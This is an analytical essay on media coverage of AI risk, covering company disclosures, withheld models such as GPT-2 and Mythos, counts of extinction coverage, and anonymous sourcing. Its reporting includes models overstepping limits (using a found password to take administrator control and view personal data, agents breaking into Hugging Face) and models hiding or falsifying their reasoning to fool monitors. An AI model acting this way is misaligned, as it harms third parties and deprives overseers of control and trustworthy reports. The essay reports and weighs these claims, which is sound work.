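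Other passages are better evidence because they describe events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills reported. One used a password it had discovered to take administrator control, and then viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. In the filing, Anthropic also says models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline, according to Nolan. These admissions are poor advertising, and Anthropic would risk being sued if it invented them.

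Anthropic partly passes Azhar's test. Its filing includes the risk, but in more guarded terms than its head of alignment research uses. State of AI had predicted in September that the lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, and in places they did. Anthropic says in the filing that AI could advance faster than its safety measures, and lists safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation as the consequences. Chakravorti notes that the company also warns there that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", so its lawyers do not regard those statements as free publicity.

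Investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares in November, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day of trading. Investors who expect extinction have no better place to put their money, so these purchases do not show that the buyers disbelieved the warning.

### GPT-2 and the danger that did not arrive

Companies have also acted on their warnings by withholding models, which gives outsiders a way to check those warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote paragraphs of passable English by repeatedly predicting the next word. The company released only a much smaller version to the public because it was worried about spam and fake news. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the full model, described a flurry of stories about research becoming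 "too dangerous to release", which was blunter than OpenAI's own wording.

Critics immediately accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2, though the model was good. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written by a former OpenAI intern who had worked on earlier text generators, describes being shocked by the quality of the model's story about English-speaking unicorns. The digital-rights group EFF thought the danger was worth debating but criticised OpenAI for hinting at it without backing it up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

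In May OpenAI changed course and began releasing larger versions in stages while outside partners studied the model, MIT Technology Review reported. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full version's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. By then five other groups had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. When OpenAI published the largest version in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

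OpenAI restricted access to the full GPT-2 model for nine months, and that period can't show what an immediate release would have done. But the full model has been available ever since and has not led to a flood of propaganda. Propagandists took up much stronger models a few years later, so OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about where the technology was heading. Critics have since had good reason to distrust claims that a model is "too dangerous to release".

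### Mythos and the danger that testers confirmed

Those words were used again in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still offered selected organisations $100 million in credits and set a price for further use. It also said that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made the most useful version of the marketing charge when she told Mashable that Anthropic had not given the rate of false alarms, a comparison with existing tools or the amount of human checking involved. Khlaaf said that vague claims without these details raised the question of whether the company wanted more investment, and that limiting access let it pass off a lack of scrutiny as a public service.

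The British government's AI Security Institute soon supplied some of the missing evidence. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it tested the model on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected system.

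In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated as high or critical in severity. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent deserved that rating. Software maintainers had so far patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The best-known dissent came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability in curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier tools. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* summarises the usual reply, that curl is unusually secure. Mozilla, however, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox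 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model.

Curl's later results support part of Stenberg's complaint. In November an Anthropic scanning service, which may or may not use Mythos, reported 45 vulnerabilities to the project. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were of high quality but far too often classed bugs as vulnerabilities. However, the service had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so it did not greatly exaggerate the danger.

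The evidence for danger was therefore much stronger for Mythos than it had been for GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing how people would misuse a text generator, whereas in 2026 government testers watched a model carry out the kind of attack that Anthropic had warned about. The decision to withhold Mythos is harder to defend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed comparable progress, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so withholding one model could only gain a little time. On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. It released one less than three weeks later, so either it developed the safeguards remarkably fast or its earlier statement was too strong.

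Neither case is directly about extinction, since both companies were worried about what people would do with their models. But the cases show that a warning can be both good publicity and true, and that outside testing identifies true warnings much faster than arguing about motives does.

### Lambert's middle position

Nathan Lambert wants people to keep debating AI disasters but stop debating extinction. He thinks attacks on power grids and engineered diseases are worth discussing because people can examine each danger and work on a remedy. He considers estimates of the chance that everyone dies useless. He also complains in Interconnects that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

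He objects to the September coverage partly because of its effect on everyone else. He writes that fear is the simplest story, and that the summer's incidents had already made the public receptive to it. He expects people who want faster development to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", leaving little room for anyone who worries about AI without expecting extinction. He also feels exposed as a supporter of open models, because he would expect severe restrictions on the next generation if somebody used one for a deliberate attack like the break-in at Hugging Face.

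Lambert's remedies are fairly conventional, and someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent could support both. Lambert argues that labs that can't do enough safety research to understand their own models should share more with outside scientists, and that the law should punish a lab whose models commit crimes, even if nobody intended them.

Lambert calls it useless to estimate the chance of extinction, yet he makes an estimate himself when he dismisses it as very low. That estimate rests on his forecast that self-improvement will be slow. A reader challenged this reasoning in a long reply under the essay, writing that the Hugging Face agents had already escaped control without any recursive self-improvement and had known that the attack was out of bounds. Lambert found it reassuring that such agents are broadly trying to do the task people gave them. The reader answered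 that people will sooner or later give an agent a badly specified or malicious task. By the end, the reader suspected that they mainly disagreed about how quickly the models would improve.

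## What the coverage actually contains

Extinction is a small part of AI news in the main counts of coverage, which stop at the end of 2024. In the largest count, about 7 percent of the articles that reported any harm from AI raised an existential risk, while half raised an economic, political or other societal one. Researchers can use such counts to check critics' claim that there is too much extinction coverage and defenders' view that newsrooms were slow to take the danger seriously. There seems to be no comparable count yet for September 2026, when the subject was widely covered.

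### How researchers count stories

To do a content analysis, a researcher picks outlets and dates, searches a database for articles about AI, and keeps either all of them or a random sample. The researcher then writes a codebook, a list of categories defined closely enough that two people should label the same article the same way. Two coders independently label a batch of articles, and the researcher checks whether they agree more often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when coders agree perfectly and about 0 when their agreement is no better than chance. A low alpha means the definitions are too loose and the final percentages partly reflect who did the coding.

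Reading 40,000 articles this way would take too long, so recent studies use a language model for most of the labelling and compare a sample of its labels with human ones. Researchers use the comparison to measure the model's recall (the share of articles in a category that it finds) and precision (the share of articles it puts in the category that belong there). They often combine the two in an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

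The choice of search terms can change the result as much as the labelling. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language newspapers for "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" and got 48,201 articles, some of them about the airline Air India. They kept only articles with AI among their three central topics, which left 8,924. If 500 of those had been about extinction, they would have made up 5.6 percent of the filtered articles but only 1 percent of the original hits.

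Searches for words about danger can similarly return irrelevant articles. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, a study of financial news, describes an article that contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only in a remark from MIT about its beneficial uses. A search for "extinction" is too narrow, because nearly all the results will be about extinction and the researcher will have no other AI news to compare them with.

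### The share that concerns extinction

The best figure comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They began with about 1.2 million links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. After limiting these to national news outlets with a usable rating for political bias, they could download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify 16,312 that reported at least one harm or risk from AI. The last column below shows the same articles as a share of all 42,853 downloaded.

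| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm | Approximate share of all articles downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election fakery | 50.6% | 19% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 13% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, emotional harm | 14.2% | 5% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, instructions for weapons | 8.3% | 3% |
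| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 3% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 1% |

An article could count under several headings. The existential category includes loss of control that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons, so extinction alone would make up somewhat less than 7 percent of the articles about harm. The 3 percent in the last column is probably too low as a share of AI news, because some of the downloaded articles would have mentioned AI only in passing.

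These figures suggest that extinction stories had not displaced coverage of present harms. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 percent of the articles about harm, nearly twice the share for existential risk. The societal category is less reliable evidence because it combines harms that have happened with predictions, such as jobs AI might take. Critics who worry about AI's use of energy and water have a stronger complaint, since existential risk got almost four times as much coverage as environmental damage.

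The labelling was imperfect. Two of the authors agreed almost completely on a sample of 1,060 harms, with an alpha of 0.97, but they had refined the definitions as they coded, and outsiders might agree less. GPT-4o did much worse, with an average F1 of 0.60 across all categories. The team therefore reported only the six categories in which recall was at least 0.70, though precision in some of them was only about 0.60 to 0.65. These errors don't change the finding that existential risk is a minor subject. A category's reported share equals its true share multiplied by recall and divided by precision. With a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.65, the true share for existential risk would be about 6.7 percent, close to the reported share because the missed cases and the false ones nearly cancel out. If the model had found every true case at the same precision, the true share would be 4.7 percent.

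The same team's second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers the same period in six countries and uses a different list of risks. Its 12,385 articles came from a search for 40 terms, including "Virtual Reality" and "Weapons System". GPT-4o's labels were much more accurate here, with an F1 of 0.90 on 300 test cases. But the category that contains extinction, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", also includes chatbots that give unreliable answers and systems nobody can explain. This category appeared in 14 to 21 percent of articles, depending on the country, so the share about extinction is lower, probably by a lot.

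Neither study shows what the articles argued. A column that ridicules extinction warnings could end up in the same category as one that endorses them. *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (University of Stuttgart, 2024) summarises a scheme, proposed by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, that would separate the two. One narrative warns that future AI could escape human control, and a second, effective accelerationism, holds that the benefits of fast development outweigh minimal risks. A third concentrates on present dangers such as deepfakes. The fourth is an attempt to balance the risks. Gilardi and his colleagues offered these categories for others to investigate and, according to Hertie School, called for independent research into the interests behind them. The share of extinction stories that endorse the warning will remain unknown until someone applies the scheme to a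 large sample.

### Older worries and business news

Fear of losing control of AI was in the news long before ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of New York Times coverage, up to 2016, and found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and was more often optimistic than pessimistic. In a review of earlier work, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) notes that concern about losing control was growing, but so were hopes for healthcare.

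Much of that coverage was business news. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues analysed leading American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found mainly business and economic themes. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". These studies use different categories from the counts of risks, so a percentage for business can't be compared directly with the 7 percent for existential risk. But they do suggest that a typical AI story in those years was about a product or a market.

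Extinction gets little attention even in financial reporting on AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted its articles into 18 topics using software that groups words that often appear together. The researchers read 20 articles from each topic to see whether they linked AI to a real or possible harm. Ten did in the topic about chips, Nvidia and OpenAI's revenue, and none did in one about analysts' expectations. The researchers then matched the 14 topics they kept to a standard list of AI risks, and gave no weight to the part of the list that includes loss of control. Individual articles may still have mentioned loss of control, but not often enough to shape a topic.

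*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. Their tone was also generally positive and became more so over time. There was little discussion of risk, and most of it concerned wrong information. These findings count against the view that extinction talk is the main distortion in AI news, because much of the coverage of subjects where people could already be hurt mentions little danger of any kind.

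### British headlines, and September 2026

Roe and Perkins analysed UK headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 and put 248 of them, or 37 percent, under the theme of "impending danger" (cited in Horváthová, 2025, *SCI-FI-PILLED MALE MYTH-MAKING*). This share is much higher than the 7 percent but does not contradict it, because a headline can warn of danger without referring to extinction. The period was also short, and it was unusual because it included the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

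Horváthová's study is a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics on how British newspapers portrayed AI as an existential threat in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Horváthová argues that the media help construct myths about technology. The dissertation is based on a close reading of selected articles, and Horváthová stopped adding articles once they offered nothing new. This is a reasonable way to find the arguments in circulation, but it can't show how common each one was. The definition of existential risk was broad enough to include autonomous weapons. Horváthová also discloses having left-wing politics and doubting that the media are independent of powerful interests, so another reader might interpret the same articles differently.

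In a pilot study for the dissertation, Horváthová found that a single event could dominate headlines for months, so Horváthová decided that a sample of two months or less would be too narrow. Likewise, a count of coverage from September 2026 alone would mostly measure the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Media critics thought the coverage had grown sharply. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) called the debate "feverish", and Prévost's *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026) described a week of media panic in France that delighted the industry. Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) said the American press had spent weeks falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. That is at best an exaggeration, since even Axios's alarming story of 9 September played down any imminent threat. Linehan's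 *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) complained more mildly that the coverage left readers without enough answers.

These critics follow the news closely, and the number of extinction stories almost certainly rose. But none of them counted other AI news, which they would need to do to know whether extinction's share of AI coverage rose, and by how much. If that share had tripled from 3 percent to 9 percent, 91 percent of AI articles would still have been about something else. To measure the change, a researcher would need to run the same search in the same outlets for some months before and after the resignation.

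### Who gets quoted

The best-known count of sources in AI coverage predates the extinction warnings. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute studied British outlets in 2018 and found that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. There seems to be no equally careful count for the extinction stories of 2023 to 2026.

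Stories about extinction risk probably depend even more on experts and company staff. A reporter covering facial recognition can interview someone the police wrongly arrested, but a reporter covering extinction risk has no victims to interview and has to ask people who make predictions. Editors can still choose to include ordinary people, who can say whether they accept the risk, and officials, who can say what they would do about it.

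Counting sources by employer could also mislead. Evan Hubinger, who said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, would be counted as an industry source, as would a spokesperson promoting the company's safeguards. To test the charge that reporters repeat companies' messages, researchers would have to code official statements separately from comments by employees speaking for themselves, former employees and anonymous sources.

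### Countries and political leanings

In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.0 percent of European and Middle Eastern articles about harm and 6.7 percent of North American ones. Africa had the lowest share. Outlets rated as right-wing raised it in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-wing outlets. In Oceania the figure for right-wing outlets was 23.1 percent, but the sample contained very few of their articles.

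The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues compared left-wing and right-wing outlets only in the United States. On AI safety and failures, left-wing outlets wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable chatbots, whereas right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm or extinction. Both covered bias, but with different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported that police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition had wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. The study had fewer than 500 articles from right-wing outlets, many of them from opinion sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters, while the left-wing group included magazines such as Slate. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the type of publication rather than its politics.

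Piper and Pearman compared newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East up to September 2024. They used two language models to identify the moral of each story, then checked whether it stressed caution through words such as risk, safety or responsibility. The share that did was 15 percentage points higher for North American articles. The gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for those articles' more negative tone, and they concluded that the caution largely reflects a general habit of negative news. Among North American articles, 33 percent of those about AI were negative, compared with 41 percent of those on other subjects.

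The conclusion may be too strong. An article can be negative because it warns about AI, so adjusting for tone can remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison with other subjects is also doubtful, because the models' published instructions were to judge how each story portrayed AI, which is an odd task for an article about something else. A moral about responsibility or trust is also very different from a warning of extinction.

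Adjusting for tone eliminated the gap with the Middle Eastern papers but left much of the gap with the Chinese ones. Chinese state media have often highlighted positive stories about AI, such as its use in finding lost children, but they also cover risks. In English-language videos posted up to early 2021, the state's international broadcaster, CGTN, discussed lost jobs and data privacy, though it also used the theme of fear to portray Americans as nervous about China's progress. Hope and pride were prominent in the same videos. CGTN and the state-owned China Daily publish in English largely for foreigners, so their output is much better evidence of how Beijing wants to present Chinese AI abroad than of what people in China read.

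### Prominence, headlines and reach

All these counts give a passing mention the same weight as a front-page investigation. Horváthová found that many articles with the right keywords mentioned existential risk only in passing. One extinction story at the top of a home page for a day may do more to set the agenda than ten short items lower down.

A headline can also be starker than the document it reports, as Fortune's headline about Anthropic's prospectus was. In such cases, a researcher coding headlines would record a stronger warning than one coding the documents. Many people see only the headline.

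The samples also leave out much of what people read and watch. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. The main counts excluded broadcasts and posts on social media, where Coxon's warning first spread. The team counted each remaining article once, whether a few hundred people had read it or several million.

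## What anonymous sources can and cannot show

Several of the most alarming stories about frontier AI depend on anonymous sources, so readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of what these sources could know and why they are talking. That trust is easier to justify for some claims than for others. An OpenAI researcher who says that colleagues are frightened has probably heard them say so, but may know only secondhand how an unreleased model behaved in a test.

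### On the record, on background, off the record

A reporter and a source are supposed to agree on terms before the source starts talking. On the record, the reporter may publish the source's words and name. On background, the reporter may publish the words with an agreed description of the source, such as "a person familiar with the matter". On deep background, the reporter may use the information but can't attribute it to anyone. Off the record, the reporter usually can't publish the information at all, although many reporters then look for someone else who can confirm it. Newsrooms define these terms slightly differently, and people who rarely deal with the press tend to say "off the record" when they mean "don't use my name".

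Large newsrooms also limit when reporters may offer anonymity. The Associated Press allows it only for information that is vital to the story and that reporters can't get otherwise, from a source in a position to know it directly. A manager must know who the source is. The New York Times tightened its rules in 2016 after some prominent mistakes. In one, unnamed officials told the paper that an attacker in the San Bernardino shooting had talked openly on social media about violent jihad. The messages were in fact private, and the paper's editor said the officials had misunderstood how social media worked.

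The description that a reporter and a source agree on is often all readers have to judge the source by. "A person familiar with the matter" could be a director who voted on it or an assistant who scheduled the meeting. Some descriptions are much more informative. The blogger bucky (2026) records in *How Talks Between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. Fell Apart* that The New York Times said it had interviewed a dozen people for its story on the failed talks, from several companies and government agencies and with a wide range of views. Readers still couldn't identify anyone, but they knew that the paper had talked to both sides.

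The Associated Press also requires anonymous material to be information rather than opinion or speculation. This is awkward for stories about AI because an employee's fear of extinction is an opinion. Widespread fear among the people building AI can still be news, but a story reporting it establishes only that they are afraid.

### Why AI employees ask for it

AI companies make their staff sign confidentiality agreements and pay them partly in shares, so an employee who talks can lose their job and a lot of money. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the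 public. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter's signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report serious dangers to officials or to people inside the company, but not those who go to the press. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, an account the researchers dispute.

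Owning shares can also make a frightened employee more believable. Anthropic had just gone public when Axios published its November story about unreleased models, and an employee with stock stood to lose money if investors took the story seriously. But Axios did not say which company each source worked for, and a source at one company could have been describing the other.

### The letter about Q*

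OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to bring him back four days later. The board's public explanation was vague, so reporters looked for a fuller one. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. According to Reuters, the letter was one item in a longer list of the board's grievances. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not reply.

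The same day, The Verge's *A recent openai breakthrough on the path to agi* (2023) cited one person who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Reuters had also reported that Mira Murati, a senior executive, told staff that the letter "precipitated the board's actions", but an OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that Murati had only described what the media were reporting. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who said it wasn't clear that anyone had written a letter.

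That makes two sources for the letter and up to three against, though The Verge and The Messenger may have talked to the same person. Counting sources is a poor way to decide, because they could know different things. A researcher could know whether colleagues had written a letter, and somebody close to the board could know whether it had arrived. Both accounts would be true if the letter was written but never reached the directors. The researchers "sent" the board a letter in one version of the Reuters text and "wrote" one in another.

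Reuters had reported one grievance among several behind Altman's firing, but other outlets made the claim stronger as they repeated it. Hetzner (2023), at Fortune, stayed close to the original, though, and wrote that a potential breakthrough "may have contributed" to the firing. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*, an article about the denial, also said that the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop the release of a "humanity-threatening AI model".

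Most of the evidence that has since emerged suggests that OpenAI's board fired Altman for reasons other than Q*. In March 2024 a law firm hired by the board concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says that the directors had come to distrust him. Testimony released in 2025 showed that before the firing Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Nobody seems to have published a letter about Q*. Reuters' sources may have heard a garbled account of Sutskever's memo, but this is a guess.

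The project itself was real. Two people who knew of it soon confirmed to The Atlantic that OpenAI had applied it to mathematics, though they doubted that it was a breakthrough that warranted existential dread. *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* had pointed out early on that any of the competing reports could be true even if OpenAI had not achieved artificial general intelligence. In July 2024 Reuters reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. Two months later OpenAI released o1, which press reports identified as the product of that work. It was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and anyone with a paid ChatGPT account could try a version of it.

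Reuters' sources were right that OpenAI had something important, but they were probably wrong about how much it mattered to the firing. It is harder to say whether the researchers were right to be afraid. The model that came out of the project did not threaten humanity. But OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and in 2026 Axios' sources named the same general method as one reason newer models were becoming harder to control.

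### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on 24 November. Sources told Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several people said they feared executives would put profits first.

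The sources also made factual claims. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced of these models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Axios described its sources as "familiar with the internal debates". A person can be familiar with a debate about a model without having used the model, so the description suits the claims about mood much better than the claims about tests. Mills did cite people with "direct knowledge of the implications" of releasing the models, but for the fear about profits rather than the tests. The article did not break down the total number of sources by company or job, or give the number behind each claim.

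The phrase "many employees" is also hard to interpret. The two companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources worked at neither. Even if all of them were current staff, they would be a tiny fraction of the workforce, and people who agree to talk to a reporter about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. Reporters can partly correct for this by asking each source how common the worry is, but an anonymous staff survey would work better. The 1,171 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July were a much larger group, but they endorsed a milder statement.

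Even so, the claim about mood is credible, because named people had already said similar things in public. Mills quoted a September post in which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". At least some of his colleagues probably share his concern.

The evidence for the factual claims is uneven. Public events support the claim that the companies hold stronger models than they sell, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The Hugging Face break-in showed that at least one company had failed to contain a model during a test. But "difficult, if not impossible" could describe a model that takes weeks of extra work to contain or one that nobody can contain, and safety researchers would react very differently to each. The claim about concealed reasoning is the most worrying and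 the least specific. Axios did not say which model concealed its reasoning, in what test, or how often. The researcher quoted in the article predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company denied that its staff were worried or confirmed that its models were out of control. Companies often decline to dispute details about unreleased products, so the lack of a denial only weakly supports the story.

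### What 25 sources are worth

Twenty-five sources would be overwhelming evidence if each of them had found out separately. But colleagues read the same internal messages and repeat each other's stories, so if one is mistaken, the others are likely to be mistaken in the same way. For example, the officials behind the San Bernardino story agreed with one another, but the story was wrong.

A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* sources each estimate how dangerous a model is, that their estimates are equally prone to error, and that the errors of any two sources have an average correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0 their mistakes are unrelated, and if it is 1 they all make the same mistake. Averaging independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. Averaging correlated ones divides it only by

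n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which is therefore the effective number of sources. With 25 sources and *r* = 0.5, the sum is 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.5) = 25 / 13, or about 1.9.

| Sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 25.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The values of *r* are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real value for AI employees. Under the formula, extra sources of the same kind soon add little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.5, interviewing 75 more colleagues would raise the effective number by less than 0.1. One person with entirely separate knowledge, such as an outside tester who had run the model, would raise it by 1 if the reporter weighted the evidence properly.

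The origin of a claim can matter more than the number of people repeating it. In June 2026 The Information cited two people who had heard Altman tell OpenAI staff that the company would at first give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, because the federal government had asked for this. Their accounts are good evidence that Altman said so, but they add nothing to his word that the government had asked. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) had only one source for the request, but that source named the two White House offices that had made it. If the source worked in government, this one account was better evidence of the request than accounts from several more OpenAI employees would have been.

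The formula does not apply to mood in the same way. If 25 employees are frightened because they have been frightening each other, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, but their influence on each other does not weaken the evidence that they are afraid.

### How the headline changed

Many readers got the Axios story through other outlets, whose wording varied. In the title for sharing the page, Axios itself wrote that employees feared the models were "too unsafe to release", but it used "too powerful to ever release" in the headline above the article. The word "ever" makes a large difference, because many of the employees in the story doubted that anyone could release the models safely as things stood, and some thought this was fixable.

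Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) combined Axios' two versions into a stronger one. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) replaced fear with terror and put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks. In the article, that phrase comes from an X post by The Tennessee Holler, a progressive outlet reacting to the news. A reader who saw only the headline would naturally have thought an AI employee said it.

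The celebrity news site TMZ ran a fairly restrained headline, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), but ended the article by telling readers that "industry leaders are seriously concerned". In the sentence just before, TMZ had reported that Axios' sources complained of nearly the opposite, that executives were out of touch with the risks.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote the same day that the alarm was "nearly universal", Raw Story reported. He may have had more than the Axios article in mind, but "many employees" does not mean nearly all employees, let alone nearly everyone.

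All three rewrites credited Axios for the claims about the models, and none cited new sources inside the companies. A reader who saw the story on four websites might have thought four newsrooms had confirmed it. In the formula, the correlation between the original and a rewrite is close to 1.

### The reported pause in cryptography research

The third story was not about extinction, but it again relied on unnamed people to describe secret work at the same two companies. This time the main claim was about an act, so it was either true or false. On 3 December 2026 The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. They said the agency had also wanted any further work to go to a small team in close contact with it. Faisal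 (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the claim then rested on unnamed sources in one outlet, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

Only a few people could know first-hand that officials had asked a company to stop work. The officials, the executives who received the request and perhaps the researchers who had to stop could all describe it accurately. A request also has a date and a recipient, and may be recorded in a document, unlike a general sense that a model is dangerous.

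*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, the day before the Times story, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. On 5 December the two companies confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had reported the weaknesses to the government.

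The companies did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely on what to disclose, which is consistent with either a pause or ordinary caution. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this as a response to people who wanted to restrict such research. The companies may have cited Goldwasser because somebody had just proposed a restriction, but the online debate that week would be enough to explain why they did.

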